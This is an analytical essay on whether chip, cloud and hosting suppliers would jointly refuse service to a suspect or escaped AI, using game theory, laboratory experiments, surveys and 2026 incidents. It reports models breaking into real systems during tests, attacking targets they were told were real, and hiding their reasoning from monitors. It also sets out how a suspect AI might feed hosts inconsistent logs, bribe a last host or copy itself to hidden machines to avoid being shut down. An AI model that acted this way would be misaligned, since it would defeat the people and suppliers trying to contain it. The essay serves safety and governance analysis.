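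Now suppose each person sees θ with a small error. Someone whose reading is below 0 stays out. Someone whose reading is just above 0 thinks there is about an even chance that the other person's reading is below 0, so they do better on average by staying out too. The same then holds for someone with a slightly higher reading, and so on upwards. Similar reasoning runs downwards from readings above 1, where investing is best whatever the other person does. The two chains of reasoning meet at one half, so each person invests only if their reading is above one half. With two players, the result is always the risk-dominant equilibrium, however small the errors are.

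Suppose each of the five suppliers refuses if its estimate of the danger is above some cut-off. A supplier whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off doesn't know whether it is more or less worried than the others, so it is equally likely to rank anywhere from most to least worried. The other four will all refuse only if it is the least worried, which has a probability of one in five. Refusing is therefore worthwhile only if a fifth of the expected loss is more than 30, so the expected loss must be above 150 and the chance of danger above 15%.

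A lower cut-off would not last. If the others refused at any estimate above 10%, a supplier whose estimate was 10% would give up 30 by refusing, for a one-in-five chance of avoiding an expected loss of 100. That chance is worth only 20, so the supplier would serve. The others would expect this and raise their own cut-offs. The five suppliers in the original example would therefore keep serving, although they would all prefer to refuse together.

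Tiny disagreements can do this much harm because, even when all five suppliers know that the danger justifies a joint refusal, they can't be sure that the others know that they know it. Suppose every estimate is within a tenth of a percentage point of the truth. A supplier at 10% knows that the others are all at 9.8% or more. But a supplier at 9.8% can't rule out that another is at 9.6%, and that one can't rule out 9.4%. After 35 steps, the chain reaches a supplier at 3%, which has no reason to refuse even if it trusts everyone.

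Executives could reach the same answer with a much cruder rule, which Morris and Shin show works in games of this kind. The rule is to treat every possible level of participation as equally likely and choose accordingly. A supplier with four competitors would give equal odds to none, one, two, three or four of them refusing, so it would again put the chance that all four refuse at one in five.

### How much the theory can settle

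Under other theories of how people choose between two equilibria, suppliers need not be as sure that the AI is dangerous before they refuse to serve it. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) compares several of these theories and finds that they agree when there are two players but generally not when there are more.

In Werner Güth's theory, each player assumes that all the others will make the same choice, so group size makes no difference. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten instead have each player expect the others to decide independently. Each supplier would then expect any other to refuse with probability 1 − (fee / expected loss). With the same fee and loss as before, these are the minimum chances of danger for a joint refusal under each theory.

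| Theory | 2 suppliers | 5 suppliers | 20 suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Güth | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Harsanyi and Selten | 6% | 11% | 27% |
| Global games | 6% | 15% | 60% |

Van Damme and Carlsson find it somewhat counterintuitive that the number of players doesn't matter in Güth's theory. They also object that the rival theories assume a certain kind of doubt, whereas global games derive it from the players' information. Still, with twenty possible hosts, the theories' thresholds range from 6% to 60%, so none of them reliably predicts what the hosts would do.

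The required chance of danger also depends on how much each supplier would lose if the AI were dangerous. In the global game, it equals the number of suppliers times the fee, divided by that loss. If the loss were 10,000 instead of 1,000, five suppliers would need only a 1.5% chance of danger. This supports the optimists' view that slight suspicion is enough if the threat is terrible enough, provided that suppliers can lose that much without going bankrupt first.

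The 15% figure is too optimistic in another respect. In Morris and Shin's example, a good enough project is worth investing in even if no one else does. But none of the five suppliers ever benefits from refusing alone, however strong the evidence. So the suppliers will serve the AI below 15%, but may either serve or refuse above it.

A law could remove this uncertainty even if it hardly ever applied. Suppose a government heavily fined anyone who served an AI that was at least 90% likely to be dangerous. A supplier whose estimate was slightly below 90% would see a reasonable chance that the other four were all above 90%, and with so much at stake it would refuse too. A slightly less worried supplier would then reason the same way, and in theory this would continue down to an estimate of 15%.

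If a body that all five suppliers trusted published a single estimate of the danger, nobody would need to wonder who was least worried, so publication would also help in that way. A joint refusal would then be possible at any estimate above 3%. Morris and Shin observe a similar effect in financial markets, which seem to overreact when central bankers state the obvious. The reaction may be rational, because traders learn from a public announcement what other traders have just heard.

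The outcome still wouldn't be certain. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007) acknowledges the criticism that public information, such as market prices, can bring back several possible outcomes. Suppliers who had all read the same warning might refuse together or serve together, depending on how each expected the others to interpret it.

A suspect AI could exploit these doubts without convincing anyone that it was harmless. If it gave one host false logs and another accurate ones, each host might be unsure what the others had concluded, and that uncertainty could be enough to keep them all serving it.

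### Known and unknown thresholds in the laboratory

Two climate experiments suggest that people can cope well with one kind of uncertainty about a catastrophe and very badly with another. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten poker chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each to a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each group member €0.05, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost a much larger sum. Before contributing, the students each proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding. The researchers didn't tell them that the game was about the climate.

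There were ten groups in each of four versions of the game.

| Threshold | Loss for each student | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 chips | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 chips | Between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Between 100 and 200 chips | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Between 100 and 200 chips | Between €10 and €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

When the threshold was 150, fifteen chips from each student were enough. A student who expected the others to contribute their share could save about €5 by keeping back the expensive chips, but would lose about €15 as a result. This is an assurance game, and almost everyone kept their promises. Two groups failed, each because one student gave far less than promised.

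When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip within that range reduced the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. An expensive chip cost €1 but was worth €0.20 to the student who paid for it (€0.15 from the lower risk, plus the usual €0.05). It was worth €2 to the whole group, so the game had become a prisoner's dilemma. At least three-quarters of the students gave less than they had pledged.

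*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested how much uncertainty destroys cooperation. Its theory predicted that groups could still cooperate if the range of possible thresholds was narrower than about 16 chips. Each version again had ten groups of ten.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
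|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

In the second version, the six groups that weren't certain to succeed each had at least a 30% chance. All the groups in the third version failed, although the range was only ten chips wider. The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same groups, so they shouldn't count as a replication.

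The effect is weaker when people can watch one another's behaviour over time. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a ten-round version run in Australia with 240 participants in groups of six. The average chance of avoiding catastrophe was 90% when participants knew the threshold was $120, and 42% when it could be anything from $0 to $240.

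Some of the groups with an uncertain threshold received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to $84 to $156 didn't help. Narrowing it to $108 to $132 raised the chance of success to 61%, but with only ten groups in each version, the difference from 42% was not statistically significant. Only two of these ten groups contributed enough to be completely safe, although another $2 or so from each person would have been enough for most of them.

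### What carries over to a suspect AI

Doubt about how much harm an AI would do resembles the students' doubt about the size of their loss, which didn't reduce their cooperation. This is encouraging for joint refusal, but the students knew that a catastrophe would cost them at least €10. A suspect AI may be harmless, in which case a supplier that refused to serve it would lose a good customer for no benefit. The students also all had the same information, so the experiments didn't test the differences of opinion that disrupt coordination in global games.

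Doubt about how many suppliers must refuse is closer to the students' uncertain threshold, and could be more damaging. Suppose the five suppliers agree on a 10% chance of danger, but think stopping the AI is equally likely to take any number of refusals from one to five. Each refusal then removes a fifth of the danger, so the assurance game becomes the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which every refusal helped a little.

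Narrowing the range can restore the assurance game. If the suppliers know that either four or five refusals are needed, the last refusal removes half of the danger. That is worth 50 to the supplier that makes it, well above the fee of 30. With three possible numbers, the last refusal is worth 33, barely more than the fee. With four possible numbers, it is worth only 25, so the suppliers are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

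Hidden copies of the AI would further weaken the case for joint refusal. If even a unanimous refusal had less than a 30% chance of stopping the AI, the five suppliers would be in Deadlock, because that chance would not be worth the fees they gave up. Investigators could therefore help joint refusal as much by finding out where an AI is running as by establishing how dangerous it is.

Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the threshold is uncertain, governments need an incentive to cooperate besides fear of catastrophe. They cite the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which restricted trade with countries that didn't join. For a suspect AI, the equivalent might be for chipmakers and network operators to stop dealing with any host that kept it running.

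### How widely people share the fear

Surveys usually ask about AI in general, not a particular system. They are still relevant, because someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is almost impossible is unlikely to put the danger from one AI at 15% based on contested evidence.

AI researchers disagree about whether the risk reaches about the level that matters here. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites data from more than 2,700 of them, between 38% and 51% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster such as a permanent loss of human control. An older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. These differences are much larger than the small errors in a global game. According to Associated Press' *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026), researchers find it increasingly plausible that an AI could break away and follow its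 own agenda, so some sceptics may be changing their minds.

The American public is worried too. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) reports a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The questions were different, so the comparison is only rough. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026) found more nervousness in Europe and North America, and more excitement in Asia and Latin America. A host in one country might therefore face a much stronger backlash from customers for serving a suspect AI than a host in another.

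Several heads of leading AI companies supported slowing AI development in September 2026, and Fudenberg and Koh note that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter calling for an international effort to develop the tools for slowing it. Fudenberg and Koh also mention critics who suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the established companies. If one developer warned a host about another developer's AI, the host might similarly suspect the developer of protecting its own business. The host would probably find the warning more credible if it were about the developer's own model.

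Governments are further apart. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats the cost of losing control as an objective fact, and suggests that later work should let the two states hold different beliefs about it. In autumn 2026, the public positions of the United States, Britain and China had little in common:

- **United States.** In mid-September, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as Associated Press (September 2026) reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* By 19 November, Trump was telling foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but still opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg (November 2026), in *Trump warns against robust regulations...*
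- **Britain.** On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be improving itself without human direction. The UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) published the appeal as *We need to draw a line in the sand*.
- **China.** In October, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The commerce ministry gave preventing misuse as one of its aims, as AsiaOne (October 2026) reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*.

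Only the British statement is mainly about losing control of AI. China's controls could reflect fear of the technology, rivalry with the United States or both, and Washington may find it hard to tell which. Politicians may also say less in public than they believe. Even so, a state deciding whether to cut off a suspect AI would have to guess how worried the others actually were, and these positions would give it little confidence that they would refuse too.

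### How suppliers responded to the incidents of 2026

In 2026, suppliers had real AI misconduct to react to. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

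A British test raised doubts that confusion was the whole explanation. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that a Claude model had attacked a real software project in July, apparently without causing harm. When the institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Two suppliers could reasonably disagree about whether the newer models had become safer or only better at recognising tests.

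The clearest restriction came from the developer, Anthropic. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding further unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic announced the suspension in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026).

There seems to be no public record of a chipmaker, cloud company, network operator or major customer withdrawing service over any of these incidents. Demand for AI hardware didn't suffer either. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026 was 103% higher than a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's summary of its filing.

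Suppliers might still refuse to serve an AI that had escaped. In these cases, the developers and testers could still stop the models, and the reported harm was small. A supplier could reasonably have put the chance of a serious loss far below 15%, and cutting off a large customer that was already investigating would have achieved little. But the incidents suggest that suppliers don't treat a confirmed break-in as enough reason to refuse. They also haven't publicly agreed on what would be enough, so in a more serious case each would have to guess the others' thresholds.

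One victim of an unreleased model was Hugging Face, a supplier that hosts AI models for developers. Mills lists the attack among the industry's most shocking safety events. The attack slightly supports the optimists' view, since it shows that some of the damage can fall on the companies that AI developers depend on.

Suppliers may never see much of the most worrying evidence. According to Mills, the strongest models at Anthropic and OpenAI were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and many employees think they are too unsafe to release. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

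If people with direct access to the models disagree this much, a data-centre owner who sees only electricity use and network traffic can hardly be confident. Mills also reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them or give a misleading account of it. One researcher expected models smarter than people to deceive them successfully. The evidence against an AI could therefore become less reliable as the AI became more capable, and suppliers would then be most likely to disagree about the systems that could do the most harm.

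## How much a supplier gains by serving when others refuse

In the worked model, a supplier gained by being the only one still serving a suspect AI only if the fee exceeded its own expected loss. Nobody has published a price for hosting an escaped AI. But companies have turned away ordinary customers and lost them to competitors, governments have argued over whether to keep supplying a rival, and a few writers have considered what a misaligned AI could offer people in trade.

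### A website that lost its host

After a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Amazon's cloud unit stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with Donald Trump's supporters. Turton (2021) reported in *Parler Is Back Online, Running On Cloud Hosting Provider SkySilk* that users had planned and supported the riot on Parler, and that Amazon said the network had failed to remove content promoting violence. Apple and Google removed Parler's app from their stores.

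Many other large web hosts then rejected Parler, according to The New York Times (2021). They didn't keep it offline for long. Snopes' *Is Parler Being Supported by a Russian Company?* (2021) found that it was partly back by 20 January, with technical support from a Russian firm. In mid-February, about a month after Amazon's decision, the site returned through SkySilk, a small provider near Los Angeles. It also relied on a Seattle firm that had once supported a neo-Nazi site.

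It is unclear what SkySilk earned from hosting Parler. Its chief executive, Kevin Matossian, gave a political reason for taking it on, saying that SkySilk was supporting free speech and "does not advocate nor condone hate". Parler can't have mattered much to Amazon's revenue, but a small host had more to gain from a well-known customer, including publicity.

The app stores were harder for Parler to replace than its web host, because hundreds of companies can host a website but almost every smartphone user gets apps from Apple or Google. Data Center Dynamics reported that both stores still banned Parler when its website came back. A suspect AI would probably also find new hosting fairly easily but have great difficulty finding new sources of advanced chips.

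Parler also made concessions, returning with new community guidelines and a promise to remove content that incited violence, according to WHYY's *After weeks of being offline, Parler finds a new web host*. So the refusal achieved something even though other firms took the business. A suspect AI's promise to behave better would be worth much less, because outsiders can't check an AI's intentions as easily as they can read a website's posts.

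SkySilk had no reason to fear that Parler would destroy it. Its main risks were bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits, so its decision is weak evidence about how a host would treat a customer that might ruin it. An AI might also avoid a delay like Parler's month offline, because it could rent machines under a false name before its first host had finished cutting it off. Investigators would then lose valuable time for tracing its copies.

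### A customer that punished the refusal

In early 2026, Anthropic and one of its customers, the Pentagon, disagreed over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's AI. Anthropic was then the only company that had supplied AI for the Pentagon's classified systems, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to put the AI to "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

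*Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk* reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted the Pentagon's wording on 23 February, so a competitor was already available when Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum the next day. Anthropic had until that Friday to relax its restrictions, or he would declare it a supply chain risk, which would bar military contractors from doing business with it. The Pentagon had previously applied this label only to foreign companies. Anthropic refused, and OpenAI announced its own contract within hours of the designation (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*).

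The contract was worth up to $200 million in revenue, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, and OpenAI's profit would be lower. On 28 February, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at almost four times the previous day's rate, according to Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge amidst deal with US Department of War* (2026), while Anthropic's Claude rose to first place in Apple's App Store. A backlash like this reduces both the gain from serving alone and the loss from refusing alone. However, these figures cover only a few days, and a data-centre operator has no consumer app to uninstall.

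The refusal may have cost Anthropic far more than the contract was worth. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* (2026) quotes a court filing by Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer. Anthropic thought hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from defence work alone might be at risk, and Rao said the total loss could reach "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic made these forecasts in March, in a lawsuit to block the blacklisting, so it had reason to stress the damage.

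If they were roughly right, the dispute was more about fear than greed. Clifton uses "fear" to mean the loss a party avoids by not being the only one to refuse. A company that accepted the Pentagon's terms stood to gain at most $200 million, while the company that refused risked losing at least ten times as much.

A suspect AI could attack a host that cut it off, although it can't blacklist anyone. A government that wanted to keep the AI running could punish the host in other ways. In the earlier assurance game between two hosts, each had to be two-thirds confident that the other would refuse before refusing itself. If the AI could inflict a further loss of 2 on a host that refused alone, the required confidence would rise to four-fifths. The game would still be an assurance game, because the AI couldn't retaliate if both hosts had shut it down.

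A host that relied on the courts for protection might wait a long time, since the law was still unsettled nine months after the ultimatum. In August 2026, a judge in Northern California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld it by 2 votes to 1 (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing in October, and in late November Morse thought the full court would probably agree to one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

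OpenAI disputed that it had undercut a competitor's principles. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a third against automated high-stakes decisions. It argued that its safeguards were stronger because the models would run only in the cloud, behind its own safety systems, with its own security-cleared staff involved. It had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms, and it opposed the designation of Anthropic. On 2 March it added contract language against using its system for domestic surveillance, including through data the government buys.

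Critics could reply that the contract still allows "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had objected to as too broad. Either way, OpenAI's reasoning is like that of a host that takes in a suspect AI because it trusts itself more than it trusts other hosts.

The dispute differs from joint refusal in several ways. Anthropic was willing to keep serving the Pentagon on its own terms, and none of the companies thought the Pentagon might destroy it. If OpenAI had refused, the Pentagon would still have had a supplier, because xAI had signed four days earlier. OpenAI's decision is therefore evidence of what a company does when it expects others to serve, not when everyone else has refused. Parler's case is closer to the latter, though SkySilk wasn't the only firm willing to help.

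### Why a government might keep supplying a rival

The United States restricts sales of its most advanced chips to China but mostly allows Chinese companies to rent the same chips through the cloud. Tan (2026) gives two examples of the resulting business, both legal, in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment. In December 2025, the Chinese technology company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 advanced Nvidia chips. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, has been using about 2,300 chips in an Indonesian data centre.

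The House of Representatives has twice passed a Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government treat cloud access as an export. The Senate didn't pass the first version. Supporters argue that it makes little sense to ban the sale of a chip while allowing its remote use, that the computing power could help China's armed forces, and that Chinese developers are using American hardware to catch up with their American competitors.

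Tan also sets out reasons for continuing to supply China. Some of them would apply to a suspect AI.

| Reason to keep supplying | Argument about China | Possible version for a suspect AI |
|---|---|---|
| Market share | American companies keep their customers and revenue | Refusing would hand the AI's business to foreign hosts |
| Leverage | The United States can use cloud controls only once, so it should save them for a greater threat | A government might wait for better evidence before using its strongest measure |
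| Intelligence | American agencies may be able to see what Chinese developers are doing | Investigators might rather watch the AI than lose track of it |
| Retaliation | China could again restrict exports of rare earths | A state that owned or protected the AI could punish those who cut it off |
| Loss of customers | Foreign data centres might switch to Chinese chips | Other customers might avoid a country that readily cuts off AI systems |

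Concern about market share explains why a state might not want to be the first to refuse, but not why it would keep serving after everyone else had stopped. The worry about putting off other customers may last longer, because Southeast Asia's market for rented data-centre space is growing quickly and countries there might prefer suppliers that scrutinise their customers less.

Waiting appeals more to a state than to a company. A government that thinks it can use a shutdown only once will want to be sure of its target, and the wish to gather intelligence gives it another reason to delay. Both reasons are reasonable, but they assume that the danger will stay controllable in the meantime. The United States can delay its cloud controls on China for a year and still apply them, but a suspect AI might use the delay to copy itself to machines that nobody knows about.

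A government might well let a foreign company's suspect AI keep running to avoid retaliation, which could be expensive. When the United States extended its export controls in 2025, China responded to them, and to American tariffs, with sweeping restrictions on rare earths. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which the US defence industry needs.

Tan says only that the failure to close the loopholes in American policy suggests it may be deliberate. Slow legislation and industry lobbying could also explain it, so the failure is not strong evidence of strategy. The participants in the debate also disagree about whether the danger is large, and the danger they are debating is a gradual loss of military and commercial advantage, not a customer that might attack its own supplier.

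A host might also serve a suspect AI, and collect its fees, while believing it had joined the refusal. According to Tan, a customer can spread its work across several data centres, hide its ownership behind shell companies and disguise its location. Cloud providers say they generally don't monitor what customers run, although they could. The agency responsible for American export controls is already overstretched, so most of the checking would fall to the providers, which would have to pay for it and lose revenue.

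### What an AI could pay its host

An AI about to lose its last host might offer a lot to keep it. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* explains why even a hostile AI could want to trade. It considers AIs that secretly work against their developers but have less than a 1% chance of ever gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI should expect its developer to replace it with a more capable AI, which may not share its goals.

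Redwood Research proposes that developers take advantage of this. The AI might reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research or point out security holes. In return, the developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees would further the AI's interests. The trustees would probably keep most of the money invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its word.

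In that arrangement, people pay the AI, and the aim is to make the world safer. A suspect AI looking for shelter would instead pay its host, which might make the world less safe. Like the paid AI, though, it would have few alternatives, so it might accept terms that a more secure AI would reject. If its developer made it a good enough offer, it might have no reason to look for another host.

Redwood Research borrows political scientist James Fearon's three reasons why two sides can fail to make a deal that would benefit both: they may conceal what they know, they may want something that neither will share, or they may be unable to guarantee that they will keep their promises. It considers the third reason the main obstacle, chiefly because people may struggle to convince an AI that they will pay. It adds that an AI would have trouble making a credible promise not to attempt a takeover, or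 to cooperate in ways that nobody could check.

A host would have that second problem. It could check whether this month's payment had arrived, and perhaps whether software the AI had written worked. It couldn't check whether the AI would keep a promise to share future wealth, or to spare the host when the AI no longer needed it. Redwood Research hopes that an AI might honour a deal that people can't verify until later, because the deal gives it a stake in a future that people control. An AI that meant to use the host's machines to take control itself wouldn't have that reason.

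Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model humanity and advanced AIs as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma between humanity and AIs, not between suppliers. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an assurance game might describe the situation instead, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest kind of problem to solve.

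Salib and Goldstein suggest letting AIs own property and make enforceable contracts for ordinary goods and services. Each exchange would leave both sides a little better off, and the prospect of many more would eventually be worth more than a successful attack. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other wouldn't help, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. Salib and Goldstein mention computing power as something people might sell, and warn that an AI without property and contract rights might try to escape to its owner's competitor in exchange for resources or some freedom.

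Salib and Goldstein find that a legal right not to be deleted secures an AI's good behaviour only if the payoffs happen to be favourable. In their example, the right guarantees 1,500 to an AI that works for people, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. People get 3,500 from the AI's work, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both sides, because together they would need more than 4,000. A host that privately offered an AI only protection from deletion would face the same problem, and the AI would also have to trust the host to keep its promise.

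Under present law, an AI that paid a host in advance would have no remedy if the host kept the money and called the police, and a host that provided service first would have none if the AI didn't pay. Each side therefore has reason to prefer small, frequent payments for services already visible. These offers are the most believable but the least like the enormous rewards that could tempt a frightened supplier.

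### When an AI has reason to keep its word

A host's ability to switch the AI off could make the AI's promises more credible. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models an AI that cares nothing for people and wants something they own, which it can buy or steal. Stealing is best for the AI if nobody responds, but worse than buying if people punish it, for example by limiting its electricity and computing power or revoking its internet access. People will punish the AI only if that leaves them better off than tolerating the theft, and if the AI expects punishment, it will trade.

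The punishments on Thompson's list largely involve services that suppliers control. If every host but one has refused a suspect AI, the AI depends completely on that host and has a strong reason to keep paying it. Its offer to pay would therefore be most credible to the last host, whose decision matters most. If twenty hosts were willing to serve it, the AI could cheat one and move to another.

But the AI's dependence may not last. It could use the host's machines to earn money, find security holes and prepare copies elsewhere, and its promises would lose their value once it could leave. The host might also hesitate to punish the AI by switching it off if it had come to rely on the AI's fees or feared prosecution for having sheltered it. In Thompson's model, an AI that expects people to tolerate theft has no reason to trade.

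Thompson is more optimistic about very powerful AIs than most writers are. Even an AI that people can't punish or escape may have reason to pay for some things in advance, because it can't steal what people haven't yet produced. A host's future electricity and maintenance might be among these things. This supports the idea that an AI would pay its rent, but not that it would spare the host once it had learned to do without one. The model treats people as a single decision-maker and has not been tested against real behaviour.

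A supplier has less to gain from serving if it doubts that the AI will pay. In the earlier example with five suppliers, each faced an expected loss of 100, and an offer of 120 to the last one turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the AI pays 30 in advance and promises the other 90 later. The last supplier gains by serving only if it thinks the AI is more than 78% likely to pay the rest. If it thinks the chance is 50%, the offer is worth 75, so the game is still an assurance game.

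A supplier that doubts the AI is safe will probably also doubt that it will pay. If the AI pays after the work is done, and a dangerous AI never pays, then a last supplier with a 10% chance of losing 1,000 would need an offer of at least 111 instead of 100. With a 50% chance, it would need 1,000 instead of 500. A bribe therefore loses value fastest when the evidence against the AI is strong, which supports the optimists' case.

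The AI could avoid much of this discount by paying everything in advance. It would need to have the money already, and if that money came from crime, the victims or the police might take it back. Useful work may be a better bribe, since a host could test a new design or a piece of software before granting more computing time. But the software might contain a hidden flaw that lets the AI take over the host's systems.

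### The gain needed to overturn an assurance game

The table below applies the worked model's test, profit against expected loss, to companies of different sizes. It assumes a 10% chance that the AI costs each supplier everything shown. The examples are invented except for the $430 billion, which is roughly Nvidia's annual data-centre revenue at its autumn 2026 rate.

| Supplier | Possible loss | Profit needed to make serving alone worthwhile |
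|---|---|---|
| Small host | $20 million | $2 million |
| Larger host | $2 billion | $200 million |
| Largest chipmaker | $430 billion | $43 billion |

The Tencent agreement works out at $80,000 per chip. At that price, a suspect AI that needed as many chips as INF Tech would pay $184 million. If a fifth of this were profit, the host would gain about $37 million, enough to turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma for any company worth less than about $370 million. At the same profit margin, the whole Tencent agreement would yield a profit of $240 million and tempt the larger host too. Existing contracts are therefore big enough to put small and medium-sized hosts in a prisoner's dilemma, provided the AI can pay.

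None of them is nearly large enough for the largest suppliers. Even if every dollar of the Tencent agreement were profit, it would be less than 3% of what the chipmaker in the table would need. At a 1% chance of disaster, the chipmaker would still need $4.3 billion. Only an extraordinary offer, such as a lasting military advantage or a share of an AI-run economy, could be large enough, and an AI would find such promises the hardest to make believable.

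The table also leaves out the owners' lives, which limited liability doesn't protect. A small host's owner who believed there was a 10% chance of a fatal catastrophe would be unlikely to accept that risk for $2 million, or for the $37 million that a contract of INF Tech's size might yield. Nobody faced that choice in the Parler or Pentagon cases, so they aren't evidence of how many owners would refuse.

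The reasons companies gave in those two cases suggest another way a joint refusal could fail. SkySilk said it was defending free speech, and OpenAI said its safeguards were better than its competitor's. Neither said it was accepting a serious danger for money. Companies naturally prefer such explanations, but if these were sincere, the host that breaks a joint refusal may be one that doesn't believe the warnings. A host worth $2 billion that put the chance of disaster at 0.1% would need only $2 million in profit to offset the expected loss.

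## How people behave in the two games in experiments

In experiments, many people cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas that they play only once, even though defecting would give them a higher payoff. Large groups in an assurance game usually end up in its worst equilibrium, despite having good reason to cooperate. None of these experiments involved refusing to serve an AI, so their results are applied to suppliers here by analogy.

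### Prisoner's dilemmas played once

In *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2021), Gächter, Lee and colleagues had 62 students at the University of Nottingham play 15 prisoner's dilemmas for money. The students learned the results only at the end, so they couldn't react to one another. Depending on the payoffs, between 37% and 77% cooperated. In a second study with eight other games, the range was 28% to 49% among students and 40% to 60% among workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

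An old index, (R − P) / (T − S), predicts much of this variation. It divides what each player gains when both cooperate rather than both defect by the gap between the best and worst payoffs. For the two hosting companies in the original prisoner's dilemma, where the agent's attacks reduce each company's payoff by 3, the index is 0.25. In the experimental games with index values closest to that, between 38% and 50% of people cooperated.

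These rates are far above zero, but they wouldn't produce many joint refusals. If five suppliers each independently had a 50% chance of refusing, all five would refuse only 3% of the time.

The people who cooperated may not have been in a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs in the tables are sums of money, and Gächter and colleagues make no claim about how those sums relate to what people value. Someone who would feel bad about exploiting a partner may prefer R to T, and would then be in an assurance game. However, few people were unconditionally generous. Only 8% of the students and 13% of the online workers cooperated in all eight games of the second study, and most people changed their choice from game to game. A company that answers to its shareholders may be less able to act on such feelings, although its executives have them too.

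### Whether fear or greed does more damage

*Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) combined 96 studies of the prisoner's dilemma with more than 3,500 participants. "Risk" is the share of P that a player gives up by cooperating with a defector, and "temptation" is the share of T that a player gives up by not exploiting a cooperator. These are versions of what Clifton calls fear and greed. Risk best explained how much people cooperated in games played once, while temptation best explained it in games with a fixed number of rounds.

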